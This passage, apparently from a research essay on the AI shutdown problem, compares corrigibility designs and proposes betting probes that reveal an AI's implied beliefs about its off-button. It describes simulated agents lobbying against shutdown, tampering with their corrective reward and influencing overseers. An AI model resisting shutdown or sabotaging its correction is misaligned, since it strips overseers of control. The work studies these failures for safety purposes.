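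Under a more flexible rule, the AI would accept only the contracts that look profitable under both p and r. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a similar idea for the buyer of the boxes, who could consider several probability distributions, judge each option by the worst of them, and so buy neither box. With this rule, Taylor's AI would pay almost nothing for the contract that pays if the button and the push disagree, and would no longer accept bets that lose money on average.

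But the rule makes the real chance of a press matter to the AI again. Suppose that chance is 10 per cent, and a trader offers the AI a press contract for 15 pence. The AI's implied probability is one half, so by its own weights it would gain 35 pence. The rule forbids the purchase because the contract is worth only 10 pence under p. If the AI could raise the chance of a press above 15 per cent by annoying the programmers, the rule would allow it to buy, so the rule that protects its money also gives it a reason to get its button pressed.

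## Do repaired designs still bet as if something false were true?

Designers can repair the compensation in *Corrigibility* without forbidding any bets. The original payment is an average over the cases without a press, and the AI can change which cases those are by building an arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails. If the designers calculate the payment at the moment of the press, from the AI's actual situation, the AI gains nothing by building the arm. It also bets on a press at the correct odds. But it still bets as if it will carry on as before after a press, which is false.

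### Compensation at the moment of the switch

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the repaired payment a corrective reward. Suppose an AI should pursue its normal goal up to a certain moment and its shutdown goal afterwards. Let h be everything that has happened by then. V_N(h) is the most the AI could expect under its normal goal if it kept that goal, and V_S(h) is what it expects under its shutdown goal. At the switch, the AI receives

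C(h) = V_N(h) − V_S(h)

and it maximises its shutdown goal plus this payment. By their Theorem 17, the AI acts in the best way for its normal goal until the switch, and in the best way for its shutdown goal after it. As with the 2015 compensation, C is a fixed amount after the switch, and before it the shutdown terms cancel, here leaving V_N(h).

The theorem assumes that the designers fix the time of the switch in advance. With a button, they can make the same payment whenever somebody presses it. If nobody does, the AI keeps its normal goal and gets V_N(h) anyway. The value of an action is therefore

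Value(a) = Σ p(h ; a) × V_N(h)

where the sum runs over everything that might happen up to the point when the button has or hasn't gone down.

In the coin example, tails is worth nothing under the normal goal, and V_N(h) stays zero even if the arm then presses the button, because the coin has already landed. Building the arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, whereas it was worth 10 under the 2015 design.

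The robot at the concert venue also behaves better if it switches to its drinks reward only after handing out the wristbands. The corrective reward then cancels whatever the robot would gain from serving extra people, so only the penalties for mistakes still count. It loses one point per 200 customers if it gives everyone a wristband and one point per 300 if it goes by looks, so it goes by looks.

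### Two prices for one event

If an AI's world model again gives a press a probability of 0.9, its fair price for a contract that pays £1 on a press is 90 pence. This is because V_N(h) measures money by the normal goal whether or not there has been a press, so a pound is worth the same to the AI in both cases. The AI therefore won't sell such a contract to the trader who offered a penny for one. If a press almost always follows a push, the AI will also pay almost £1 for a press contract that is refunded unless somebody pushes, so its bets no longer reflect the false assumption that presses are independent of pushes.

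But after a press, V_N(h) describes a future that won't happen, in which the AI goes on pursuing its normal goal.

| Case | True probability (p) | Implied belief (r) |
|---|---|---|
| No press, AI keeps working | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Press, AI shuts down | 0.9 | 0 |
| Press, AI keeps working | 0 | 0.9 |

The trader only has to reword the contract so that it pays £1 when the AI shuts down, instead of when somebody presses the button. Then the AI will again sell it for a penny and lose 89 pence on average.

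She can do even better by trading both contracts. She sells the AI a press contract for 89 pence and buys a shutdown contract from it for a penny. If somebody presses the button, the AI shuts down, so she pays £1 on the first contract and receives £1 on the second. If nobody does, neither contract pays, so she keeps 88 pence either way.

The AI's prices all come from r, which would normally rule out a Dutch book. But r gives a probability of 0.9 to the only case in which the AI would win, and if the button works perfectly, that case can't happen. In that situation, these two trades are a Dutch book. The 2015 design avoided this problem because its implied belief gave probability only to cases that could occur.

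Armstrong's original method implies the same belief, but it needs a real wire that sometimes fails. With a corrective reward, the AI calculates what it would achieve if it kept its normal goal, so there is no wire to tamper with. The method's other problems remain. A free warranty against a failed shutdown would still make the AI want the button pressed, and the trouble it expects from people after a failed shutdown would still make it want to prevent the press.

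Pricing a press correctly also has a drawback, because the AI can then gain by making a press more likely. If an AI with a corrective reward holds a contract that pays £1 million on a press, raising the chance of a press from 0.9 to 1 increases its expected payout by £100,000. The AI in the 2015 design has no such incentive, because it is indifferent to whether it wins a bet on a press.

### A factory, a gamble and an arm

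In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tested a corrective reward on a simulated AI that runs a car factory. In each time step, the AI can build ten petrol cars, worth two points each, or ten electric cars, worth one point each. People gradually turn against petrol cars and press a button at the end of the sixth step, after which the AI loses two points for each petrol car it builds. The AI can also give up one car to lobby for an earlier or later press. It predicts its simulated world perfectly and finds the best plan by exhaustive search.

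Without a correction, the AI lobbied for a later press even when one attempt delayed it by only a tenth of a step. With the corrective reward, it never lobbied at any of the strengths Holtman tried. It built petrol cars until the press and electric cars afterwards.

Holtman then switched off lobbying and offered the AI a gamble in the third step. If it won, it would make 20 cars in that step instead of 10. If it lost, it would make none, and a small arm would press the button. The arm came with the gamble, and the AI gave up nothing extra for it.

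| Chance of winning | No correction | 2015 design | Corrective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Declines | Gambles | Declines |
| 0.4 | Declines | Gambles | Declines |
| 0.5 | Declines | Gambles | Either |
| 0.6 | Declines | Gambles | Gambles |
| 0.7 | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

An even chance of 20 cars is worth ten cars on average, so the gamble itself breaks even at a 0.5 chance of winning. The uncorrected AI needs better odds because losing also makes the press come sooner, and it would then build electric cars instead of petrol cars for three steps. In the simulation, each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so this extra loss is about 24 points. The AI should therefore gamble only if its chance of winning is above about 0.69, which fits the table.

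Under the 2015 design, the AI gambles at any odds, as expected from the coin example. Holtman also found that the 2015 formula fails when the AI is certain that a press is coming, because the average over cases without a press is then undefined. The simulator treated this average as zero, and the AI went back to lobbying.

With the corrective reward, the AI judges the gamble by its real odds. But it still breaks one of the requirements set by Soares and colleagues, that an AI should have no reason to press its own button or otherwise cause a press. At odds of 0.6, it accepts a gamble that has a 40 per cent chance of pressing its button. The risk of a press doesn't deter it because it gives the press no weight, though it isn't trying to get the button pressed.

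Holtman proposes letting the AI take the same gamble without the arm and making the arm expensive to build, so that the AI would gamble without building it. This works only if the AI never gains by causing a press. In another simulation, pressing or disabling the button changed the number of cars the AI made in that step. The AI left the button alone if touching it reduced that number by 1 per cent, but pressed or disabled it if doing so raised the number by 1 per cent.

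Designers can make a button hard to disable. In Holtman's example, a remote centre keeps sending the AI signed permission to continue with its normal goal, and the AI treats silence as a press. The AI would have to break the encryption or attack the centre to disable this button. But an outsider can still make either worthwhile by offering the AI a large enough contract that pays if nobody presses the button.

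### Tampering with the correction

Outsiders can also pay the AI to delete its corrective reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that deleting it wouldn't change the AI's expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the whole of V_S(h), which should make the arrangement more stable.

In one of Holtman's simulations, a visitor offers the factory AI some new petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The AI refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying against the press. Adding a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to its reward function raises the number of cars needed to about 5,000. But a very large penalty lets someone who threatens to alter the reward function extort cars from the AI, even if the threat isn't very credible.

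The AI can also tamper with the calculation of V_S(h), for which it imagines an AI that has only the shutdown goal. After a press, the real AI would act exactly like the imagined one, but their code would differ. A device that reads the code and sabotages only the imagined AI would lower V_S(h) and so raise the payment, without ever activating in reality. Holtman's AI builds this device when it can, then lobbies for an early press to receive the payment sooner.

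A contract could have the same effect as the device. Suppose the AI agrees to pay a trader £1 million after a press if its code contains only the shutdown goal. It will never have to pay, but if money matters under the shutdown goal, the contract increases the AI's corrective reward. Holtman's improved version prevents this by giving the imagined AI the same code as the real one, so neither a device nor a contract can distinguish between them.

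### Preparing for the press

The false belief also affects how the AI invests. In the sixth step, Holtman's AI stops production to install equipment that would double its output of petrol cars, even though it can predict that people will press the button at the end of that step, before it has used the equipment. In another simulation, the AI will lose its electric car production in the tenth step unless it gives up one petrol car in the third. It keeps the petrol car, and later it can't build anything.

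Holtman cautions that it isn't quite accurate to say this AI believes nobody will ever press the button. Its calculations include an exact prediction of the press, which affects what it does in some unusual cases. Bets on the press are one such case, since the AI bets at the correct odds and is wrong only about what happens afterward.

Holtman offers two remedies for the lack of preparation. The first adds a penalty of 10,000 points to the normal goal whenever the AI could achieve very little under its shutdown goal. The AI then gives up the petrol car to protect its electric car production. It still acts as if it will keep its normal goal, but that goal now includes staying ready for a press of the shutdown button.

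The second remedy pays only 90 per cent of the corrective reward. A press is then worth

V_S(h) + 0.9 × C(h) = 0.9 × V_N(h) + 0.1 × V_S(h)

so the AI acts as if one press in ten will really change its goal. In the simulation, this was enough to stop it building a second assembly line that nobody could switch off, but it also began to lobby slightly for a later press. The remedy makes the AI's implied belief more accurate, and that is exactly why it starts lobbying. An AI that takes full account of what a press will do to it is the unmodified AI that the designers started with.

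Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compare compensation with what they call causal indifference, which is Taylor's design without the die and with equal weights on the two goals. Half of the AI's score comes from a world where the button is pressed, so it prepares for a press and avoids building helpers that it couldn't shut down. The drawback is that the AI falsely treats the button as independent of the people who push it, so its bets imply the wrong probability of a press, though it is right about what it will do afterwards.

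Causal indifference also gives the AI no reason to keep people informed. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. What the person knows affects whether they ask it to stop, but the chatbot scores each action with their instruction already fixed, so it gains nothing by telling them something that might change their mind. Carey and Everitt's proof that the design leads to safe shutdown has to assume, among other things, that the person will still ask for a shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse.

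### Bob's walk across London

Researchers still disagree about whether compensation solves the problem. Soares's online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Yudkowsky, tells of a computer scientist who suggests a series of clever fixes, one of which is equivalent to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. An AI like that would terrify its user after every setback so that the user always pressed the button. Because it believes a press is impossible, it could then act as if setbacks never happened.

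A reply posted online gives the example of two people walking around London. Bob is heading for Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If the button is pressed, a device records where Bob is and adjusts his reward by the difference between the two journeys. For example, if he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

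Bob has no reason to press Alice's button or keep her from pressing it. He also wouldn't frighten her after a setback. If a closed road adds 15 minutes to his walk to the bridge, the device calculates the payment from where he is now, so he has lost £15 whether or not she presses. Soares's objection applies to the 2015 design, but not to one that calculates the payment at the moment of the press.

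The reply claims only to solve the narrow problem of changing an AI's goal without giving it a reason to control the change. It concedes that Bob won't choose a route that also passes near St Paul's if it takes even one second longer, however likely Alice is to press her button. He acts as if the button won't change where he is going. If the device also compensated him for his side bets, he would charge only a penny for a contract that pays £1 if he ends up at St Paul's. Acting this way would matter much more for an AI that needs to prepare for a safe shutdown than it does for Bob on his walk.

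### No preference about how long to run

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved that under some innocent-looking conditions, an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to do so. Thornley's proposal, which doesn't involve compensation, is to build an agent that has no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time.

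Thornley wants the agent to have what philosophers call a preferential gap between a short run and a long one. The agent has no preference between the two, and still has none if either improves slightly, for example by one extra paperclip. A tie wouldn't be enough, because the extra paperclip would break it.

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent is shut down. The July 2026 version of the proposal proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. It therefore acts as if nothing it does can change when it will be shut down.

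Thornley's example is an AI that wants paperclips and can either allow people to shut it down or resist.

| | Chance of one step | Chance of two steps | Paperclips if one step | Paperclips if two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists the shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time it could run, and allows the shutdown because that gives it one more paperclip in both cases. Resisting would mean giving up a paperclip to change how long it runs, and it has no preference about that.

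Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this reasoning to a bad argument for tax evasion, on which you shouldn't pay because you would rather have kept the money whether or not you end up in jail. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley anticipates this kind of objection with an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. You should pay because you care about your windscreen and paying makes it less likely to be smashed. Thornley's agent doesn't care how long it runs, so it can ignore how its choices affect that without making a mistake.

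Thorstad describes the agent's choices as neglecting a correlation, while Thornley describes the same choices as reflecting a missing preference. As with Mr Smith and his wife's operation, we can't tell from the choices alone which description is right. Thornley's seems better for an agent trained to lack that preference, since its world model can still predict that resisting would keep it running.

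Thorstad's other objection is that Thornley's agent can miss out on rewards. In one example, an agent can run for two steps or press a button that gives it three more steps, and it can collect more coins in the longer run. Thornley's agent chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer run offers. The designers can't easily avoid this loss, because an agent that runs longer to collect more coins also has a reason to resist shutdown.

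### Bets on the length of a run

Suppose a trader offers Thornley's agent a contract that pays £1 if it is shut down after one step. Comparing the options length by length doesn't settle whether the agent should buy, because buying is better if its run is short and worse if it is long. To price the contract, the agent needs to weigh the lengths against each other, most simply by giving each a fixed weight. If the weights are equal and money is equally useful in both cases, the agent's fair price is 50 pence, whatever the real chance of an early shutdown.

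Thornley uses bets to argue that a competent agent will never give any possible length a probability of zero. If it did, no evidence could raise that probability, and the agent might accept a bet that loses it a farm if that length occurs and wins it nothing otherwise. Fixed weights bring back a milder form of this problem. An agent with one chance in a million of surviving a shutdown command would pay up to 50 pence for a contract that pays £1 if it survives. This is Hudson's objection, mentioned earlier, expressed as a bet.

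Fixed weights would also bring back the lottery trick, since the agent could arrange to be shut down unless its ticket wins.

Gaps in an agent's preferences also expose it to money pumps, sequences of trades that leave it worse off by its own standards. Suppose the agent can have a short run with five paperclips. It has no preference between this and a particular long run, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the long run and a short run with four paperclips, so it may swap again, losing a paperclip for nothing. The loss isn't guaranteed, because the agent chooses at random and may refuse either trade. Thornley's answer is resolute choice. In this example, an agent that has turned down the short run with five paperclips won't later accept the one with four.

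When every option leaves some chance of every length, an agent with fixed weights avoids this particular pump because the weights give it a definite ranking of all its options. Thornley expects that condition to hold outside the laboratory.

### Training such agents

In 2026 experiments that Thorstad discusses, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave as Thornley proposes. Some agents collect coins in small grid worlds, where they can press a button to delay shutdown. Each agent plays the same grid 32 times in a row and gets less reward for its coins the more often it has already chosen a run of that length. The best strategy is to vary the length at random and collect as much as possible each time.

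On new grids, agents trained with two different algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing each of two lengths half the time. Both collected about 74 per cent of the coins available for the lengths they chose, 11 and 18 per cent more than agents trained in the usual way.

The team also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices of the same kind. Before training, Qwen gave the longer run a probability of 99.5 per cent and Llama gave it 79 per cent. After training, both models gave it a probability close to 50 per cent and still almost always chose the best option for each length.

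A harder test used 500 prompts with choices like the one between allowing and resisting shutdown. In each, the model could make a longer run more likely, which raised its expected score but lowered its score for each length. The models hadn't seen choices between uncertain outcomes in this training. The average probability of influencing the shutdown fell from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen, and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. Influencing the shutdown was the most likely answer to more than half the prompts for each model before training, and to about 1 per cent of them for Qwen and none for Llama afterwards.

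Control prompts suggest that the two models learned different things. In these prompts, influencing the shutdown raised the score for every possible run length. Thornley's agent should influence the shutdown in that case, and Qwen favoured doing so. Llama remained reluctant, so it may have learned to avoid options that affect shutdown rather than to ignore how long it runs. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model could gain a longer run by influencing a human overseer. Training reduced how often it did this from 91 to 47 per cent.

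## How would a betting probe detect an implied belief?

Each of these designs makes an AI bet as if a particular claim were false, so well-chosen bets should help to show which design an AI has. A betting probe is a set of such bets. The experimenter finds the AI's fair prices for contracts on its shutdown button and compares them with the prices each design implies.

The methods for finding prices come from experimental economics. There is also a precedent for offering an AI linked contracts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models for the probabilities of logically related events and calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning from their answers. We work out the choice of contracts, the number of offers a noisy agent needs, and the table of predicted prices ourselves, using the formulas in earlier sections.

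### Choosing the contracts

The experimenter starts with a suspect event and a second event that normally goes with it. For a shutdown button, these are a press (the button going down) and a push (someone pushing it). Suppose again that people push with probability 0.2 and that the button goes down exactly when someone pushes it. The experimenter offers three contracts that each pay £1, one on a press, one on a push, and one on both together. A fourth contract is a called-off bet on a press, refunded if nobody pushes.

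The probe also needs control contracts on events that have nothing to do with shutdown. If an AI prices heads on a fair coin at 30 pence, we can learn very little from its prices for the button. Another useful control is a pair of related events, such as someone flipping a light switch and the lamp coming on. An AI that treats the switch and the lamp as independent is probably bad at correlations in general. If it prices them correctly and misprices only the push and the press, the fault has something to do with the button.

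### Finding a price by halving

The simplest way to find a fair price is to ask a series of yes-or-no questions. The experimenter offers the AI a contract for 50 pence. If the AI buys, its fair price is at least 50 pence, and the next offer is 75. If it refuses, the next offer is 25. Each answer halves the range of possible fair prices, so seven answers narrow it from £1 to about 0.8 pence.

Suppose the AI's fair price for "push and press" is 10 pence. It refuses to buy at 50, 25 and 12.5 pence, then buys at 6.25 and about 9.4, then refuses at about 10.9 and 10.2, so the experimenter knows the price is between 9.4 and 10.2 pence. Running the search again with the AI as the seller should give the same answer. If the selling price is clearly higher, the stakes are probably too large for every pound to be worth the same to the AI.

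An AI that looks ahead has a reason to answer dishonestly, because the next price rises if it accepts an offer and falls if it refuses. If its fair price is 90 pence, it can turn down the contract at 50 in order to buy it at 25. The experimenter can prevent this by drawing one price at random before the search and sealing it in an envelope. The AI's answers then determine only whether it buys at that price, and can't change the price itself. If the sealed price falls within the narrow range left at the end of the search, the experimenter asks the AI directly whether it would buy at that price.

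It also helps to carry out a trade on only one contract, chosen at random at the end. Otherwise the AI might refuse one bet because of another it already holds.

### Paying for an honest price

The experimenter can ask the AI for the most it would pay for a contract, instead of searching for that price, if the payment rule makes a truthful answer the AI's best choice. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which dates from 1964, does this by having the experimenter draw a random price after the AI answers. If the drawn price is below the AI's stated maximum, the AI buys the contract at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no trade.

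*A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) explains why an agent doesn't benefit from misreporting. The price an AI names affects whether it buys, but not what it pays. If it names too low a price, it misses some profitable purchases, and if it names too high a price, it sometimes has to buy at a loss.

Suppose the AI's fair price is v, it names y, and every drawn price between zero and £1 is equally likely. Its expected gain is

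vy − y²/2 = v²/2 − (v − y)²/2

The agent's average payoff is highest when the price it names, y, equals its fair price, v. But a small error lowers that payoff very little. An agent that names 20 pence when its fair price is 10 loses only half a penny on average, so it might not bother to answer carefully if doing so takes much effort.

A scoring rule pays for a stated probability directly, without a purchase. The payment depends on the number the AI states and on whether the event happens. A rule is proper if an agent that wants to maximise its expected payment does best by stating its own probability. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, based on a score that Glenn Brier proposed for forecasts in 1950. If the AI states y, it receives 1 − (1 − y)² pounds if the event happens and 1 − y² if it doesn't. For an AI that gives the event a probability of v, the expected payment is

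1 − v(1 − v) − (v − y)²

Only the last term depends on y, so the AI should again state v. Stating 0.20 instead of 0.10 costs it a penny, twice as much as before.

Both calculations assume that every pound is worth the same to the AI. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) avoids this assumption by varying the chance of winning a prize instead of its size. The agent gets the larger of two prizes if its error is smaller than a number drawn at random, so its attitude to risk no longer matters. In *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy (2026) recommends another method, a list of 100 choices. In each row, the agent chooses between a prize if the event happens and a lottery for the same prize. The lottery's chance of winning is 1 per cent in row 1, 2 per cent in row 2, and so on up to certainty. One row is drawn at random, and the agent gets the option it chose there. The row where the agent switches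 from the event to the lottery gives its probability for the event. Healy points out that choosing honestly is then best for any agent that wants the option it prefers in whichever row is drawn.

Payment can also give an AI a reason to influence the event. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, describe someone who takes a multiple-choice test and is then paid for judging whether their answer was right. If they can't tell which answer is correct but can see that one is wrong, they may earn the most by choosing that one and confidently saying it is wrong. The formulas above show a similar problem for the button. The quadratic rule pays an ordinary maximiser most when a press is either certain or impossible, and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism pays it more the likelier a press is. The press should therefore be unriggable while the bets are open. For example,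 a person behind a locked door could push the button when a random number generator produces a chosen number.

In all these methods, an "honest" price is the one that is best by the agent's own objective. The methods reward the agent for naming that price, so they measure the implied belief, r. If an AI with counterfactual weighting prices a press at 50 pence, that is its honest answer, even though its world model gives a press a probability of 0.2.

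The experimenter can look for that second number by asking the AI, without payment, how likely a press is. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison with language models. They ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that neither answer influences the other. They don't try to pay the models, because it is hard to make a language model believe in a reward and hard to justify assuming what it wants. A betting probe can also use separate conversations, but it has to assume something about what the AI wants. If the AI says 20 per cent and bets at 50 pence, either its objective is unusual or one of the two answers is unreliable.

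### Testing for independence

Before interpreting the prices, the experimenter should check that a single probability distribution could have produced them. Suppose the AI prices a push at 20 pence but "push and press" at 25. A trader can buy the first contract from the AI and sell it the second. The second pays only if the first does, so the trader makes at least 5 pence whatever happens, and no implied belief fits both prices. With more contracts, the experimenter can use Andrews and Sarkar's linear program to find the largest profit a trader could guarantee. The experimenter can run this check before anyone knows which events will happen.

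If the prices are consistent, the experimenter compares the price of "push and press" with the product of the prices of "push" and "press". The two are equal for an AI with counterfactual weighting. An ordinary maximiser prices all three contracts at 20 pence, so its price for "push and press" is five times the product, which is 4 pence.

The called-off bet provides a second check, since an ordinary maximiser will pay almost £1 for it, while an AI with equal counterfactual weights will pay only 50 pence.

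Neither check is informative for the 2015 design. In this set-up a push always causes a press, so the AI prices a push, a press and both at zero. These prices technically count as independent, because zero times zero is zero. The AI has no fair price for the called-off bet, because it acts as if the refund were certain.

### How many offers does a noisy agent need?

Real agents don't always answer the same question in the same way. A common way to model this is the logit rule, which Yamin and colleagues include in their broad class of nearly rational agents. If buying a contract would bring the agent an expected gain of g, it buys with probability

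1 / (1 + e^(−g/s))

Here s measures the noise, in the same units as g. The agent buys half the time when g is zero and almost always when g is much larger than s.

Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether an AI's fair price for "push and press" is 10 pence, as counterfactual weighting with equal weights implies, or 20 pence, as accurate beliefs imply. The experimenter can offer it at 15 pence, halfway between the two. An AI whose price is 20 pence would gain 5 pence by buying, and one whose price is 10 pence would lose 5. The experimenter repeats the offer in fresh conversations and takes the majority answer. The table gives the number of offers needed to keep the chance of a wrong verdict at or below about 5 per cent, whichever of the two prices the AI has.

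| Noise (s) | Chance of the better choice on each offer | Offers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pence | 73% | 11 |
| 10 pence | 62% | 45 |
| 25 pence | 55% | about 270 |

Doubling the noise, s, roughly quadruples the number of offers needed to detect a given gap between two prices. The same gap can therefore take few offers to detect in one agent and very many in another, so the experimenter should estimate s from the control contracts first.

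Noise also limits the halving method. If s is 10 pence and the fair price is 10 pence, the AI wrongly accepts the first offer, at 50 pence, less than 2 per cent of the time. It wrongly accepts the third, at 12.5 pence, 44 per cent of the time, and its answers to every later offer are also close to random. The experimenter should use halving only to find the rough region, then make repeated offers there.

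The experimenter still needs 45 offers with the called-off bet, under the logit rule with s at 10 pence. The two fair prices are 50 pence and £1 instead of 10 and 20 pence, so the experimenter could offer the bet at 75 pence, which is 25 pence away from each. But the bet goes ahead only if somebody pushes, which happens one time in five, so the expected gain or loss is again 5 pence.

Raising the stakes works better. With contracts that pay £5, the expected gain or loss rises to 25 pence. The AI then makes the better choice 92 per cent of the time, and three offers are enough. This assumes that the noise stays at 10 pence. If it grows in proportion to the stakes, the experimenter gains nothing. Larger stakes also make it less likely that every pound is worth the same to the AI.

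### What each design should pay

The next table gives the fair price, in pounds, that each design implies for four contracts. The first pays on a press, the second pays if a push and a press both happen, and the third pays if a fair coin lands heads. For the last column, the experimenter ties the button to the coin, so the button goes down on tails and stays up on heads. Nobody pushes it during that trial. The AI knows how everything works but can't influence any of it, and a pound is equally useful to it under the normal goal and the shutdown goal.

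| Design | Press | Push and press | Heads | Heads, with the button tied to tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximiser | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2015 indifferent agent | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Fixed-proportion mixing (0.75 on no press, 0.25 on a press) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual weighting (0.5 on each) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Corrective rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
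| Effective disbelief in a press | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Every design prices the untied coin at 50 pence, which makes it a good control. Tying the button to the coin leaves the coin fair, but three of the designs change their price. The 2015 agent considers only the cases without a press, and the coin lands heads in all of them. Fixed-proportion mixing gives those cases three quarters of the weight, so it prices heads at 75 pence. Counterfactual weighting sets the button directly in the AI's calculations. This removes the button's link to the coin, so the price stays at 50 pence.

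A coin wouldn't reveal fixed-proportion mixing if the two weights were equal, because the tied and untied prices would both be 50 pence. The experimenter could instead use a die and have the button go down unless the die lands on six. An AI with equal weights would then price a bet on six at 50 pence instead of 17.

Two pairs of rows in the table are identical. An AI with corrective rewards prices all four contracts like an ordinary maximiser, because its false belief concerns what happens after a press. To tell the two apart, the experimenter needs a fifth contract, which pays if the AI shuts down. The ordinary maximiser prices it at 20 pence and the AI with corrective rewards prices it at zero.

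The 2015 agent and the agent with effective disbelief also give the same four prices. They differ once the button is pressed. The 2015 agent then pursues its shutdown goal and will price a new coin toss at 50 pence. The other agent's reward is now constant, so it is indifferent to which bets it makes and has no fair price for anything.

A single set of prices can also match a design by accident. An AI with fixed-proportion mixing would price a press correctly if its designers happened to put a weight of 0.2 on that case. The experimenter can check for this by raising the chance that the random number generator calls for a push, say from 0.2 to 0.6, with the AI's knowledge. The ordinary maximiser's price for a press then rises to 60 pence, while the price set by the AI with fixed-proportion mixing stays at 25. An AI with counterfactual weighting still prices a press at 50 pence, but its price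 for "push and press" rises from 10 to 30 because it gets the chance of a push right.

### Choosing a currency

The table depends heavily on the assumption that money is equally useful under both goals. That may well be false, since an AI that has shut down can't spend anything. If m_a and m_b are again the values of an extra pound under the normal goal and the shutdown goal, an ordinary maximiser with accurate beliefs prices a press at

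0.2 m_b / (0.8 m_a + 0.2 m_b)

If money is nine times as useful under the normal goal as under the shutdown goal, the AI's price for a bet on a press falls from 20 pence to less than 3. If the shutdown goal has no use for money, the prices of that bet and of "push and press" are both zero. If the button is pressed when the coin lands tails, the AI then prices a bet on heads at £1, because it doesn't mind losing money when it shuts down. These prices match the 2015 agent's in every column, although this AI receives no compensation for a press.

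Hossain and Okui suggest paying in chances of winning a prize, which works for agents who value a second pound less than the first. It doesn't solve the problem here, because the whole prize is worth less to the agent after a press.

Designers who run the probe on their own AI can create a suitable currency by adding the same small reward for tokens to both goals and paying out the contracts in tokens. An ordinary maximiser would then price a contract on a press at 0.2 tokens, while the 2015 agent's price would still be zero, because its compensation cancels whatever it wins or loses after a press. An outsider can't rewrite the AI's goals, so they would have to find something the AI already values equally under both.

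*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) offers a way to avoid comparing the value of money between outcomes. In its example, which resembles Mr Smith's, a woman's husband is paralysed, and she would value money more if he recovered. Suppose he has an even chance of receiving an experimental drug or a placebo, and she doesn't know which. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which one he took. We can ask her to make two bets on the placebo, one called off unless he recovers and the other called off if he does. Within each bet, money changes hands only in cases where it has the same value to her, so the two prices reveal her beliefs. Comparing them shows how likely she thinks he is to recover with the placebo, which is the same as without any trial.

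The same method works for a button. The experimenter tosses a coin in secret. On heads, people push the button with probability 0.2 as usual, and on tails with probability 0.6. The contract pays £1 if the coin landed heads. If the bet stands only when the button is pressed, an ordinary maximiser prices the contract at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25 pence. If the bet stands only when the button is not pressed, the price is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67 pence. These prices don't depend on m_a or m_b, as long as neither is zero. Together, they also determine the probabilities of a press. Odds of 25 to 75 imply that a press is a third as likely after heads as after tails, odds of 67 to 33 imply that no press is twice as likely after heads, and only 0.2 and 0.6 satisfy both conditions.

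This method measures what the AI's world model predicts, so it doesn't replace the ordinary contracts. An AI with fixed-proportion mixing gives the same two prices, 25 and 67 pence, because its weights multiply every outcome with a press by the same factor. The experimenter can still distinguish this AI from an ordinary maximiser that has less use for money after a press by changing the chance of a push and checking whether the price of a press changes. An AI with counterfactual weighting prices both called-off bets at 50 pence, because it acts as if the press were unrelated to how often people push.

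The 2015 agent has no fair price for a bet that is called off unless the button is pressed. An ordinary maximiser prices the same bet at 25 pence if it has even a slight use for money after a press. If money is completely useless under the shutdown goal, the ordinary maximiser has no fair price either, and the experimenter has to pay in something else.

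## What could make a betting probe give the wrong answer?

Suppose a probe offers an AI a bet that pays £1 if a button goes down and is refunded if nobody pushes the button. The AI will pay at most 50 pence. The button goes down whenever somebody pushes it, so the bet is worth almost £1, and the AI's low price suggests counterfactual weighting. But an AI with an ordinary objective could offer the same price. It might be wrong about how the button works, or its designers might have given it a fixed assumption, which no evidence can change, that pushing the button doesn't affect whether it goes down.

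We can call these the mistaken AI and the dogmatic AI, and the one with counterfactual weighting the weighted AI. The experimenter needs to know which of the three is setting the price, because the mistaken AI only needs better information, while the weighted AI may be working as its designers intended.

### Why a better payment rule doesn't help

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988) examines lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes as ways of paying an expert for a probability. All three reveal the expert's own probability if the expert's utility is linear in money. If it isn't, the lottery still works as long as the expert has no other stake in the event, but the other two methods become accurate only as the payments shrink towards zero. An expert with both non-linear utility and another stake can give the wrong probability under any of the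 three.

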